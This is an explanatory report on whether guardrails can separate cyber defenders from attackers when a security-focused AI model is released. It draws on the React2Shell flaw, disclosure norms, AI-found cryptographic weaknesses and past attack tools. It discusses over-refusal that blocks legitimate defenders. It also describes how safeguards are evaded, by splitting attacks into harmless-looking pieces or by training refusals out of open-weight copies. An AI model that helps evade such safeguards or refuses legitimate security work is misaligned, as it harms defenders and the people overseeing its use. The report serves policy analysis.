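# Whether guardrails can separate defenders from attackers when a cybersecurity AI is released

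## What defenders and attackers share, and how a cyber assistant can be released

A cyber assistant is an AI model that specialises in computer security or is notably good at it. Security staff use such models to find flaws in software, test networks and take apart malicious programs. Most of this work is dual use, meaning it helps both people who protect computer systems and people who break into them. A company that builds a cyber assistant therefore has to decide who may use it and which requests it should refuse, while knowing very little about most of the people who will use it.

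React2Shell, a flaw from late 2025, shows why it is hard to separate defenders from attackers. It was in React, a very popular free library for building web applications, and the people repairing it and the people exploiting it worked with the same code in the same week.

### One flaw from discovery to repair

A vulnerability is a flaw in software or hardware that someone can use to break its security. One such flaw, in how React decodes data sent to a server, let someone without an account run their own code on that server. React (2025), in *Critical Security Vulnerability in React Server Components*, rated it 10.0, the highest score on the standard severity scale. Lachlan Davidson, a researcher outside the React team, reported it on 29 November 2025 to Meta, the company where React began.

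At this stage, a defender and an attacker would both ask a cyber assistant to look for vulnerabilities in some code. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives the example "find vulnerabilities in my code", a request that could begin a responsible repair or a break-in. Checking whose code it is wouldn't help much either. Davidson was studying other people's code, which anyone can read, as a lot of honest security researchers do.

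The next step is to show that the flaw is real. CERT/CC, a US centre that coordinates vulnerability reports, defines an exploit as software that uses a vulnerability to achieve some effect. Sometimes the only effect is to demonstrate that the vulnerability exists, and a minimal exploit of that kind is called a proof of concept. Software makers want one because it lets them confirm a report quickly. In *Establishing a Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program to Work With Security Researchers* (2026), the US cybersecurity agency CISA and four partner agencies say an ideal report includes a minimised proof of concept. They also advise companies to let researchers exploit a flaw only as far as needed to confirm it. A defender and an attacker would both ask the model to write code that triggers the flaw. Their requests differ afterwards, when the attacker wants the code to do something useful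 on a victim's machine.

Davidson (2025) at first withheld his own demonstrations, explaining on his website, in *React2Shell (CVE-2025-55182)*, that he was "giving people time to patch". But the silence also hurt defenders. Fake proofs of concept spread within about a day, and some publications and vulnerability databases cited them. The fakes worked only on servers whose owners had deliberately exposed dangerous functions, so an administrator who tried one and saw nothing happen might wrongly conclude that the server was safe. A genuine demonstration was circulating about 30 hours after the public announcement, and Davidson released his a few hours later. The security company Rapid7 (2025) soon had a module for the flaw in Metasploit, its collection of ready-made attack code that testers and intruders both use.

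Meanwhile, the React team had written a fix on 1 December and published it on 3 December, after working with hosting companies to test it and put temporary protections in place. React (2025) reported in *Denial of Service and Source Code Exposure in React Server Components* that other researchers found two more vulnerabilities while trying to get past the fix. It still blocked the original attack, but one of the new flaws could hang a server and the other could leak source code. The first repair for the hanging problem was incomplete, so users had to update again. The team called such follow-up discoveries "generally a sign of a healthy response cycle".

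A defender testing a patch asks for a way to bypass it, and an attacker asks for the same thing. The attacker can also compare the old code with the new, which can reveal where the flaw was. Anthropic gives this as a reason for blocking automatic exploit generation in its Claude Fable 5 model.

Publishing a fix repairs the product, but copies already running stay vulnerable until somebody installs it. CERT/CC draws this distinction between a product and its instances. Cloudflare's *React2Shell and related RSC vulnerabilities threat brief* records scanning and attempted exploitation within hours of the announcement, before a working proof of concept was public, although some of those early attempts may well have relied on fake proofs of concept. JPCERT/CC, Japan's computer emergency response centre, later reconstructed what happened to a single unpatched server. *Multiple Threat Actors Rapidly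 Exploit React2Shell* (2026) dates the first intrusion to 5 December, when someone installed software to mine cryptocurrency. Others then installed backdoors, which are hidden ways back in. Over three days, more than 100 internet addresses sent the server suspicious requests. The owner learned of the intrusions from a user, who had noticed that an intruder had replaced the website with a warning, in four languages, to install the React fix.

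Most organisations install fixes far more slowly than that. According to Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026), an account of the telecom company Verizon's yearly breach report, the median time to patch a vulnerability fully had risen to 43 days from 32 the year before. Organisations had completely dealt with only 26% of the flaws that CISA lists as known to be used by attackers. These figures predate the surge in AI-assisted vulnerability research. Kutscher (2026), in *M-Trends 2026*, estimates the mean time to exploit a vulnerability at minus seven days, so exploitation often begins before a patch exists. The two numbers describe different sets of flaws and should not be subtracted. Still, they suggest that defenders would benefit greatly from help with finding and updating exposed machines.

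At the installation stage, the requests overlap only in part. Both sides want to know which machines still run the vulnerable version. A company scans its own network and an intruder scans everybody's, but in this case well-meaning researchers scanned strangers' systems too. Davidson thanks a colleague for helping to build scanners and reconnaissance tools and to alert the people affected. After that, defenders ask how to upgrade and what to look for in the logs, while attackers ask for help with staying hidden, which gives a guardrail some basis for telling them apart.

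The last task is malware analysis, which means taking malicious software apart to learn what it does. JPCERT/CC's staff listed nine files from the compromised server, identified most of them and published the addresses of two machines the intruders used to control their tools. A cyber assistant could do much of this, but it could also explain to a criminal how a rival's malware works, or write new malware. SC Media's *AI-generated React2Shell malware infects 90-plus hosts* reports that the security firm Darktrace caught AI-written malware that used this same vulnerability to mine cryptocurrency on other people's machines.

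### Permission

Security professionals also attack systems. In a penetration test, they attack a system with its owner's permission to find weaknesses before somebody else does; a red team does the same on a larger scale. *Technical Guide to Information Security Testing and Assessment*, from the US standards agency NIST, describes testers launching real attacks on real systems with the tools attackers use. These tests can damage the systems, and the guide calls for management approval to be finalised and documented before testing starts.

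Apart from the owner's approval, a good penetration test looks a lot like a real attack. The law accordingly focuses on authorisation more than the method of entry. The main American computer crime statute, U.S. Code's *Fraud and related activity in connection with computers*, covers access "without authorization or exceeding authorized access". Under section 1 of the UK's *Computer Misuse Act 1990*, the offence is access that the person knows is unauthorised.

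A client can give permission by signing a contract, and a company can give it by publishing a policy that invites outsiders to test its products. CISA and its partners offer model wording for such a policy, in which the company promises that it "will consider your research to be authorized". At least in the United States, the government also tolerates some research without explicit permission. In 2022 the Department of Justice told federal prosecutors not to charge people for good-faith security research, meaning research that avoids harm and aims mainly to make systems safer. But the department's *Department of Justice Announces New Policy for Charging Cases* adds that claiming to do research is not a "free pass", and gives the example of someone who finds flaws in order to extort the owners.

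A request to an AI model doesn't normally show whether the user has a contract authorizing the work or is acting in good faith. The user can claim either, but the claim may be false. Anthropic makes a similar point about penetration testing and exploit development, where it says the question that separates legitimate from harmful work is "who is doing the work, and under what authorization?"

### Forms of release

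How much a developer can learn about its users, and what it can do about them later, depends on how it releases the model. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) describes six levels of release, from fully closed to fully open. Four arrangements matter most for cyber assistants. In three of them, the developer hosts the model, meaning that it runs on computers the developer controls and users send requests to it. In the fourth, open weights, the developer publishes the model's parameters, the numbers that make it work, and anyone can download and run it.

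| Form of release | What the developer can see | What it can change | What it can withdraw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted for everyone | Requests, answers and basic account details, within its privacy terms | The model and all its guardrails, at any time | Any account, or the whole model |
| Hosted for verified users | The same, plus a checked identity and some evidence of security work | The same, with looser or tighter refusals for each group | Verified status, or the account |
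| Hosted for chosen partners | Use by organisations it picked and knows | The same, plus the terms agreed with each partner | A partner's access |
| Open weights | Almost nothing, unless users volunteer it | Later versions only | The official download, but no existing copy |

*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) gives a fuller list of what a host can do, including limiting the rate of requests, investigating abuse and updating safeguards. The host loses these powers over any copy that somebody downloads. The new owner can retrain it, remove its safety mechanisms, connect it to other tools and pass it on without the developer's knowledge.

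The same paper credits open weights with allowing private use, independent auditing and less dependence on a handful of companies. Privacy matters to security teams because they work with unpublished flaws and confidential code that they may not be free to send to an outside company. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes release from access, which also depends on practical matters such as having the computers to run the model. A lone criminal may be unable to run a very large model with open weights, but a small hospital's IT department probably couldn't run it either.

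### Guardrails and the two ways they fail

A guardrail is any measure meant to stop harmful use of a model. Anthropic and OpenAI both combine four kinds, each using different information.

With trained refusals, the developer trains the model itself to decline certain requests. The model can base its decision on the conversation and any files or tools the user has connected, but it may use little of this. *A New Framework for Cybersecurity Refusals in AI Agents* (2026) reports that models commonly decide based on the web address in a request without checking what is at that address. It proposes that an agent, a model that uses tools to carry out a task, should inspect the target before deciding. Inspection would help when a practice system happens to look like a famous website, but it would not reveal whether the owner of a real website had hired the person asking.

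A classifier is a smaller AI system that reads requests or answers and decides whether to block them. It too works from text, but the developer can adjust it without retraining the main model. Anthropic sets its classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless so that fewer harmful ones get through, and calls these requests the safety margin. *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (Linder, Segal and colleagues, 2026) argues that developers should stop judging stated intent. They would instead weigh what an answer contributes to an attack, and how risky and technically complex it is, against its value for defence and how often legitimate users need it. This approach is more consistent than banning whole topics, and harder to get around through persuasion. It also gives a hired tester and an intruder the same answer if they send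 the same request.

Access checks bring in facts about the person, such as identity, employer and line of work. They are the only one of the four to do so before the model answers. Verified access, in which the developer relaxes refusals for users it has checked, is based on them. But checking a person doesn't show whether a particular job is authorized. Someone who works for a security firm may have permission to attack one client's network on Monday and no permission to attack any network on Tuesday.

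Monitoring after the fact draws on the most information, because the developer can look across many conversations and accounts. The developer can then catch a user who has split an attack into harmless-looking pieces, which Linder and colleagues say existing refusals handle badly. But by then the model has already answered. Closing an account does not take back an exploit the user already has, and in the React case attackers needed only hours.

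Of the four guardrails, only trained refusals are built into an open-weight model, and users can train them away. A developer can publish a classifier alongside the model, but whoever runs a copy decides whether to switch it on.

Every guardrail sometimes blocks defenders by refusing legitimate requests (false positives) and sometimes misses attackers by allowing malicious ones (false negatives). Making a guardrail stricter usually means that it misses fewer attackers but blocks more defenders. Because attackers are probably a small minority of users, most of the users a fairly accurate filter blocks may still be defenders.

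The harm from each mistake also varies. The harm from missing an attacker depends on uplift, which is what the model lets an attacker do beyond what existing tools and models already allow. A model that wrote a working React2Shell exploit on 30 November 2025 would have given an attacker something almost nobody had. A week later, it would only have saved them the time needed to search for an existing one. A blocked defender loses time, which is harmful when intruders are already scanning. Blocked defenders and attackers may also switch to another company's model, and in February 2026 OpenAI expected that many capable models would soon be available, some with open weights.

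Whether guardrails can stop attackers without also stopping the defenders who need the same help depends on whether a developer can learn enough about who is asking and with whose permission. A company that hosts its model can try one approach, watch what happens and revise it, but a company that publishes the weights has to get it right before the first download.

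## Coordinated vulnerability disclosure and how far it applies to a model

Long before AI, security researchers who found a flaw in a popular product had to decide whom to tell, because the information was useful to both defenders and attackers. After years of argument, most researchers and software companies settled on coordinated vulnerability disclosure, in which the finder reports the flaw privately to those who can fix it and publishes it once it is fixed or a deadline passes. Davidson and the React team did this in 2025. AI developers have started to borrow from the practice, although its rules were made for single flaws and a model can find many. Anthropic, for instance, gave chosen software makers early access to its Claude Mythos Preview model.

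### From secrecy to deadlines

In the 1980s, people who found a flaw usually told the company that made the product (the vendor) and no one else. The US government funded CERT/CC in 1988, after a self-spreading program called the Morris worm disrupted much of the early internet. CERT/CC passed reports to vendors and generally published nothing until a fix existed. Many researchers came to think that this let vendors ignore their reports, since a flaw the public didn't know about did the vendor no harm.

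In 1993 Scott Chasin started Bugtraq, a mailing list whose subscribers posted flaws in full, often with working exploits. Supporters of this "full disclosure" argued that attackers already knew about many of the flaws, that administrators needed the details to protect themselves, and that vendors acted only when embarrassed. Vendors replied that the postings armed criminals. Scott Culp, who managed Microsoft's security response centre, argued this in a 2001 essay, *It's Time to End Information Anarchy*, blaming published exploits for that year's worms, such as Code Red and Nimda. He wanted researchers to stop publishing instructions for exploiting flaws, but he didn't object to them discussing the flaws.

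A deadline proved to be a workable compromise. In 2000 CERT/CC announced that it would publish flaws 45 days after the first report, with or without a fix, though it allowed exceptions. This gave vendors time to work in private while assuring researchers that vendors couldn't stall indefinitely. People called this "responsible disclosure" until about 2010, when Microsoft began to promote "coordinated" instead, because the older name implied that anyone who published early was irresponsible.

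### The procedure

CERT/CC's *CVD Guide* describes the process for everyone involved, while two international standards cover the vendor's part. ISO/IEC 29147 covers how a vendor receives reports and publishes advisories. ISO/IEC 30111 covers how the vendor handles a report internally, from verifying it to releasing a fix.

Coordinated vulnerability disclosure begins when the finder writes to the vendor's security contact, names the product and version, and explains how to trigger the flaw. If the finder can't reach the vendor, or if dozens of vendors ship the same faulty code, a coordinator such as CERT/CC can take over the correspondence.

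The vendor then acknowledges the report and checks whether the flaw is real and how serious it is. The acknowledgement matters because a researcher who hears nothing for weeks has little reason to keep waiting.

Meanwhile the flaw is under embargo, meaning that everyone who knows about it keeps it secret until an agreed date. This is awkward for open-source projects because they normally work in public, where anyone could see the fix being developed. OpenSSF's *Guide to implementing a coordinated vulnerability disclosure process for open source projects* therefore recommends a private place to develop the patch and an embargo list of people who will be told early. The React team did something similar when it brought in hosting companies before its announcement. Each extra person makes a leak more likely, though. Even without a leak, CERT/CC's *Troubleshooting Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure*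 treats the embargo as "effectively moot" once there is evidence that attackers are using the flaw.

While the vendor writes and tests the fix, an authorised organisation gives the flaw a CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) number, which lets news stories, scanners and vendor advisories all refer to the same flaw. Publication follows, usually with an advisory from the vendor and a longer technical account from the finder. CERT/CC then lists one more phase, deployment, when system owners apply the fix.

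Project Zero, a Google team that looks for flaws in widely used software, including other companies' products, sets the best-known disclosure deadlines today. Google Project Zero (2019) gives vendors 90 days to release a fix. If they do, the team publishes its report 30 days after the fix so that users have time to install it. Otherwise it publishes on day 90. The team allows only seven days when attackers are already using the flaw.

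Since July 2025 Project Zero has also published a short notice within about a week of reporting each vulnerability. According to *Google Project Zero Changes Its Disclosure Policy* (2025), the notice gives the vendor, product, filing date and deadline, but no technical details. Willis (2025), announcing the trial for Google, explained that a chip company may fix its code long before phone makers put the fix into their products. The notice gives phone makers advance warning that they may need to add a fix.

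These deadlines can make a flaw public before its fix is released. On 13 October 2014, Google's Project Zero told Microsoft about a Windows flaw that let an ordinary user gain administrator privileges. Microsoft scheduled a fix for its regular update on 13 January 2015 and asked Google to wait. Google published the flaw with a proof of concept on 11 January, when the 90-day deadline expired. Chris Betz, a senior director at Microsoft's response centre, complained that customers might suffer as a result. A month later, Google added a grace period of up to 14 days for vendors that already had a fix scheduled.

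### Does disclosure speed up repair?

Google's strictness makes sense only if the threat of publication changes what vendors do. Ashish Arora, Ramayya Krishnan, Rahul Telang and Yubao Yang tested this in *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (2010). Using combined records from CERT/CC and SecurityFocus, the website that hosted Bugtraq, they compared how fast vendors patched public and secret flaws. A flaw can become public while the vendor is still working on it, so they estimated the chance, at any given moment, that a vendor without a patch would release one. Disclosure multiplied that chance by nearly two and a half. If the chance were constant over time, an average wait of 100 days would fall to about 40.

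Vendors also responded faster to severe flaws, and open-source vendors were faster than closed-source ones. A second dataset gave consistent results. But early publication was not random, and the flaws that become public early may be easier to find and fix. The data also come from the early 2000s, when many vendors had no real process for handling reports. More recently, vendors took an average of 52 days to fix the flaws Project Zero reported in 2021, down from about 80 in 2018. This drop is consistent with the earlier results, but there was no comparison group and vendors were probably improving for other reasons too.

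Publication also helps attackers. In *Before We Knew It* (2012), Leyla Bilge and Tudor Dumitraș searched records from 11 million computers for attacks on flaws that were still secret. They identified 18 such flaws, which attackers had used for an average of 312 days before anyone published them. After publication, attacks rose by a factor of 2 to 100,000. Secrecy had not protected the early victims, but there were few of them.

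Attackers can also develop exploits quickly by comparing a patch with the old code. In *Automatic Patch-Based Exploit Generation is Possible* (2008), David Brumley and colleagues built a system that did this for five Microsoft programs and produced exploits, often within minutes. In 2006, Arora, Anand Nandkumar and Telang saw a related effect using decoy computers that recorded attacks. Attacks fell when a vendor patched a flaw that was already public, but they spiked and then gradually declined when the patch was the first public sign of the flaw.

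Disclosure therefore helps most where users install fixes quickly. Project Zero's 30 days are shorter than the 43-day median for full patching in Verizon's breach report, so by that measure a typical organisation would still be exposed when the details came out. This gap matters less for the browsers and phones that Project Zero often studies, because they update themselves, but it is a real worry for the servers and industrial equipment that don't.

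### From a flaw to a model

Coordinated disclosure works because the report concerns one flaw, the product has an owner who can repair it, and the report becomes nearly harmless once people install the repair.

A cyber assistant can find flaws in many kinds of software, including software its developer has never seen. The developer can't notify every vendor whose product the model might break, and a vendor couldn't do much if warned only that a strong model was coming. In August 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic, Amazon Web Services, Microsoft and more than 100 other companies published a similarly general warning. According to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026), they wrote in an open letter that organisations had only months to prepare for AI-enabled attacks. A hospital could learn from such a letter that it should hurry, but not which of its machines to repair first.

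Before releasing a model that can find software flaws, a developer can run it on important software, report the flaws it finds to each vendor and wait for the fixes. This is the most useful part of coordinated vulnerability disclosure that carries over to a model. Once a flaw is fixed, later users of the model can't exploit it on an updated machine.

Before release, the developer can use the model to check public code for flaws, but not the private systems inside most companies. After release, people may find more flaws with the model than the developer did, by giving it better tools or more computing power. Maintainers need time to check each report, and some of them are volunteers. Programmers also keep writing new code with new flaws. So the developer never reaches a point where all the flaws are fixed and the embargo can end.

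A model's danger may fade once defenders have it too. They can check new software before shipping it, so the number of flaws that this particular model can find should fall. This is a good argument for giving defenders access early. But the number falls only where somebody finds and fixes the flaws, and old equipment that nobody updates stays exposed to every later copy of the model.

Deadlines are harder to apply to a model than to a software flaw. A flaw has a deadline partly because somebody else may find it. Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart of the RAND Corporation studied more than 200 exploits for secret flaws and estimated in *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (2017) that outsiders found and published about 5.7% of such flaws within a year. For a model, the corresponding risk is that somebody else builds one as good. If a competitor publishes a comparable model after six months, a developer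 that holds its own back for a year gives defenders six months at most. A sensible deadline would depend on forecasting when competitors will catch up, which is much harder than counting 90 days from the report of a flaw.

A deadline for releasing a model would also have nobody to enforce it. Project Zero's deadline works because the finder and the vendor are different people, and the finder can publish even if the vendor objects. An AI developer sets its own release date and can move it earlier for commercial reasons or later to favour its partners. An outside body could hold the developer to a date, but that would be a new institution rather than something borrowed from vulnerability disclosure.

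The presumption in favor of publication applies to a model, but less strongly. Disclosure norms expect anyone who wants to keep a flaw secret to justify it, because defenders outside the embargo need the information too. The same reasoning supports publishing what a model can do, how developers tested it and, eventually, the flaws it found. It also means that a developer who restricts a model indefinitely should have to explain how small defenders will manage without it. It doesn't justify publishing the weights, because the case for publishing a flaw depends heavily on a fix being available. Publishing either is irreversible, which people accept for a flaw because they can install the fix.

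### AI-found weaknesses in cryptography

Some discoveries made in 2026 fall between a single flaw and a general ability. Public-key cryptography lets two computers that have never been in contact agree on a secret key and check each other's identity. It relies on mathematical problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly. If someone finds a faster method, every product that uses the affected algorithm becomes weaker at once.

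At first Anthropic simply published what its models found. Its *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses* describes two attacks from July 2026, one on HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme, and one on a deliberately shortened version of AES, the most widely used cipher. Neither attack affected a system in real use, so delaying publication would have protected nobody. Publication also let others check the work. In *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), the cryptographer Matthew Green explains that anyone can test the HAWK attack by running it on a weaker version of the scheme and seeing whether it recovers the keys. He adds that a subtle speed-up like the AES result needs experts to check that the formal proof states the right theorem. On 30 November Anthropic also published a set of papers on lattices, a leading mathematical foundation of post-quantum cryptography, which is designed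 to resist future quantum computers.

Anthropic treated other findings differently. In a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) said that researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. The companies had told the US government and consulted it on what to disclose and when. They restricted access to the findings and withheld their methods and the exact dates of discovery. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) traces the private talks back to the summer and reports that Google was also involved, to a lesser extent. According to VandeHei, the companies thought they could plausibly break the encryption with enough computing power, but had not done so.

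The public learned of this on 2 December, when the National Security Agency (NSA), CISA and the White House's cyber office said in a joint statement that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography in current use, but that there was no "immediate and widespread threat". The NSA, which protects American secrets and breaks foreign codes, separately urged the owners of national security systems to move faster to post-quantum cryptography. The AI companies say the post-quantum standards don't share the weaknesses. *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat* (Paoletto) reports that eight large technology companies backed the NSA's call the same day. A day later NIST (2026), which sets the civilian standards, said it remained confident in its post-quantum algorithms and told organisations to "aggressively accelerate" the switch, but nobody officially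 named the weakened algorithms.

Parts of this look like ordinary disclosure, with a private report, an embargo and then an announcement that points to a remedy. But it is unclear who should receive the report, because no vendor owns a piece of mathematics. The companies went to the government, and therefore to the NSA, which has a professional interest in weaknesses that others haven't fixed. Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, argues that NIST should speak for the government instead, and that independent cryptographers should get briefings and be free to discuss them. He notes that only people with access to classified information can say whether the NSA already knew.

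The repair is also very slow. NIST published the first post-quantum standards in 2024, but organisations still have to implement them in browsers, servers, payment systems and hardware that may stay in service for decades. Anthropic and OpenAI had expected their migrations to take several years and now aim to finish in the first half of 2027. Partial migration doesn't always help. Valsorda (2026), in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, points out that identity checks become secure only when a system no longer accepts any vulnerable key.

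Even a complete migration can't protect encrypted messages that an adversary has already recorded and could decrypt once a method becomes available. The computer scientist Steven Bellovin, in SMBlog's *The NSA's New Advisory on Encryption Algorithms* (2026), thinks this matters mainly to people with very long-lived secrets. The NSA wants to keep some secrets for 75 years or more, but he isn't worried about someone reading his shopping history that far in the future.

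Keeping the algorithms' names secret didn't work very well either. The NSA had to tell operators which algorithms to look for, and Valsorda inferred from its list that the problem was probably in a widely used family called 256-bit elliptic curves. Hurst (2026), in *Why the NSA wants you to hurry*, was less sure, because the agency's earlier guidance had already recommended the alternatives. Like a software patch, the repair instructions gave outsiders a clue about the flaw, but most defenders still had to guess which algorithms were affected. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*, describes online fears that banks were days or weeks from being vulnerable. Soghoian worries that panicked, rushed upgrades will take important systems down.

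Naming the algorithms while withholding the method would have been a compromise, similar to Project Zero's early notices. It would have shown attackers which algorithms to target with their own models. But the NSA's list may already have revealed much of that, so the added risk was probably small, although only people who know the method can judge.

The companies and the government also disagreed about whether the research should continue. According to VandeHei, the Trump administration asked the companies to pause it, partly because intelligence officials feared that China could steal it. It is unclear whether all of them paused it. Soghoian cites a Reuters report of 6 December that the NSA had already shut the research down and proposed conditions for any that continued, including security clearances and a "first look" at findings.

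Goldwasser (2026), in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, argued against slowing down discovery out of caution about publishing. Shafi Goldwasser won the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, for work on the foundations of cryptography, and she co-founded a company that sells encryption products. She accepts careful disclosure, particularly when people need time to assess a discovery and protect deployed systems. But she argues that people trust a cryptographic system because it has survived serious attempts to break it, and that nobody can assume mathematical discoveries will stay inside one country or a few laboratories. Anthropic and OpenAI cited her argument in their own statement.

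The disagreement depends largely on how soon others would find the same weaknesses. A pause mostly keeps defenders ignorant if rivals are months away, but if they are five years away, it could give everyone time to migrate, while continued research would create something worth stealing in the meantime. Two companies separately found weaknesses, which suggests that the strongest models find them easily, and much faster than RAND's figure for ordinary flaws would imply. But both companies are American and at the frontier, and they haven't said whether they found the same weaknesses, so their discoveries are weak evidence of how close anyone else is.

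Withholding the method does not stop another user from asking the model that found it to look again, so Anthropic and OpenAI said they were adding safeguards to stop their commercial and internal models from helping to develop new attacks on widely used cryptography. Those safeguards will have trouble distinguishing legitimate researchers from attackers. A penetration tester can show a client's permission, but a cryptographer who wants to test an algorithm has no owner to ask for it, and would send the model much the same request as a spy. If a model with this ability had open weights, its users could remove the safeguards, and defenders would have to rely on finishing the migration first.

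## Published attack tools and the export rules on intrusion software

A cyber assistant that scans networks or writes exploits is more like an attack tool than a vulnerability report, which describes one flaw in one product. Security professionals have been releasing attack tools since the 1990s. SATAN and Metasploit were free to anyone. Cobalt Strike's makers sold it only to buyers they had checked, but criminals obtained it anyway.

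### SATAN

Dan Farmer and Wietse Venema wrote SATAN, the Security Administrator Tool for Analyzing Networks, to help administrators find the weaknesses an intruder would look for. When a user pointed it at a network, it listed the common problems it recognised, with a tutorial on how to fix each one, but it didn't break in. Farmer and Venema explained in *What SATAN Is* (1995) that intruders had been exploiting these problems for a long time. They also had more intrusive tools, which they chose not to give away.

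They also staged the release. *Summary*, a post on a system administrators' mailing list, reproduces their plan. Selected experts would get the program on 24 February 1995, some major sites on 15 March, and the public on 5 April. The documentation would be public from 15 March. CERT/CC (1995) examined a pre-release version and published a list of the problems the program looked for, so that administrators could fix them before the public release.

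Much of the reaction was alarmed. Brown (1995), in *California biker lets Satan ride out on the Internet*, quotes an industry newspaper that compared releasing SATAN to "mailing assault rifles to 5,000 random homes". Farmer lost his job at Silicon Graphics over the plan to release it. CERT/CC was calmer. It noted that the flaws were not new, but it expected malicious use and thought an easy tool would raise the threat to sites that hadn't fixed them. It also warned that other people could add code that broke in. Brown notes that although the flaws were all public, in practice only dedicated administrators knew where to read about them. SATAN therefore still gave unskilled attackers some help.

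Two days after SATAN's release, Christopher Klaus, who made a competing scanner called ISS, joked in *SATAN ATTACKS EVERYWHERE* (1995) that the internet had survived the hordes, though it was far too soon to tell. CERT then warned SATAN's own users in *Vulnerability in SATAN* (1995) that version 1.0 could let an outsider take over the machine running it.

Better evidence comes from 4,299 incidents reported to CERT/CC between 1989 and 1995. Howard (1998), in *Security Incidents on the Internet*, found that the number of incidents had been growing by 41% to 62% a year but fell slightly in 1995, the year SATAN came out. Only 2.6% of the incidents mentioned any scanner. SATAN appears in 21 incidents and ISS in 93, although ISS had been out about two years longer.

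But most scans probably went unreported. Howard cites one military estimate that victims reported about 1 attack in 140, and another of 1 in 8. He also calculated that nearly all severe incidents reached CERT/CC. If he is right, there was no wave of serious SATAN break-ins in 1995, but there could have been a lot of unreported scanning.

Defenders don't seem to have made much use of SATAN either. In late 1996 Farmer used it to check about 2,200 machines, most of them running websites for banks, newspapers, government bodies and other prominent organisations. *Shall We Dust Moscow?* (Farmer, 1996) reports that nearly two thirds of the prominent sites had serious potential vulnerabilities, about twice the rate among machines he picked at random. Few people seem to have noticed the scans, as he received only three e-mails about them, according to *Testing methodology*, another part of his write-up.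 Farmer said that this was not a definitive statistical survey, and he had no figures from before SATAN to compare it with. Still, 20 months after SATAN's release, anyone could have used a free tool to find serious potential vulnerabilities at most of the prominent sites he checked.

### Metasploit

Metasploit can break into computers. In 2003, HD Moore was a penetration tester at a small security company, working with exploits from the internet. Many were useless on a real job because they relied on fixed memory addresses and came with no explanation of the flaw's limits. He built Metasploit as a framework that lets the tester choose an exploit and a payload (the code that runs on the target once the exploit works) and launch them together.

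Moore released Metasploit to everyone, without vetting. In *Metasploit and Money*, Moore (2010) recalls that version 1.0 came out in October 2003 with 11 exploits, and that most people who didn't ignore it called it a terrible idea or badly made. Version 2.0 followed six months later with 19 exploits, all rewritten from scratch. By March 2007, Metasploit had 177 exploits and 104 payloads, according to InternetNews' *Speedy Security Exploits with Metasploit 3.0* (2007). Rapid7 bought the project in 2009 and promised in *Metasploit Rising* (2009) to keep it open source. Rapid7 sells paid editions but adds new modules to the free one first.

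Critics expected attackers to use the exploits before defenders could patch. Moore acknowledged this nervousness in eWeek's *Open-Source Tool Roots Out More Exploits*, an early report on the project. He answered more firmly in Route Fifty's *How zero-day exploits can improve security* (2012), saying that "the bad guys don't use Metasploit". He said criminals had their own tools, and almost every exploit in Metasploit had already turned up in real attacks.

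The first half of that answer is too strong. InternetNews had reported five years earlier that people had used Metasploit maliciously against Windows flaws that had no patch. As for the second half, one gang having an exploit is very different from everyone having it. TechTarget's *Metasploit Review* describes an Oracle flaw for which the framework gained an exploit before Oracle released a fix. Attackers were already using the flaw, but users who had no patch now had to worry about every other attacker as well. Moore also says that his team massively improved most of the exploits it rewrote, which weakens his answer because reliable exploits are as useful to intruders as they are to testers.

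Nobody has a good count of the break-ins that Metasploit enabled or prevented. *Comparing Vulnerability Severity and Exploits Using Case-Control Studies* (2014), by Luca Allodi and Fabio Massacci, came closer than most, using a method from medical research on smoking and cancer. It found that a proof of concept predicted real attacks much better than a flaw's official severity score did, and that an exploit for sale on the black market predicted them best. This fits Moore's claim that criminals have their own suppliers. The study doesn't show whether publishing an exploit is harmless or causes attacks, because researchers and criminals both prefer to write exploits for flaws worth attacking.

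### Cobalt Strike

Raphael Mudge released Cobalt Strike in 2012. Red teams that have broken into a client's network use it to control the machines they have taken over, move to others and stay hidden while the client's security staff try to catch them. Fortra, which now owns it, says the product "aspires to differ little from the advanced threat malware it emulates". A licence starts at $3,540 per user per year, according to Fortra's *Request Cobalt Strike Pricing*, and only vetted buyers can get one.

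Fortra says its staff screen every order and trial request for signs of deception, and check foreign ones against US government lists of prohibited parties. They then assess the risk, considering where the customer is and whether it has a plausible use for the product. Customers must agree to use it ethically, and some must also certify how they will use it. The trial version is worse at evading defences, and the full version puts a customer identifier in the files it generates so investigators can trace a misused copy to the buyer.

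The vetting does catch people. A post on the Cobalt Strike blog describes a trial request that appeared to come from a detective in a small-town police department. The identity and address looked fine, but staff couldn't see why a small police force would need the product, so they refused. A strangely written follow-up then came from the same e-mail address, under the name "Minolta Copier". The company concluded that somebody had hacked the department, and it phoned to warn them. An identity check alone would probably have passed this request. But staff would also have refused a small police force that did want to test its own network.

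Criminals instead stole older versions of the product, removed the licence checks and shared these "cracked" copies. Cobalt Strike (2021) understated the problem when it accepted that the product would inevitably "occasionally be misappropriated". Microsoft says that attackers used a cracked copy in the 2021 attack on Ireland's health service, taking over more than 80% of its IT system. It also says that in two years hackers used such copies to try to infect about 1.5 million devices. Microsoft's *Stopping cybercriminals from abusing security tools* (2023) links ransomware families associated with cracked copies to more than 68 attacks on healthcare organisations in over 19 countries. It also reports that groups acting for Russia, China, Vietnam and Iran used cracked copies. These figures cover attacks in which Cobalt Strike played some part, and many of the attackers would presumably have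 found another tool without it.

MDSec, which sells a rival product called Nighthawk, concluded that trial copies running on a customer's own machines are among the most likely sources of leaks, so it doesn't offer them. It also sets a high price and a minimum number of users to deter everyone except established red teams. This makes vetting easier but also excludes small defenders.

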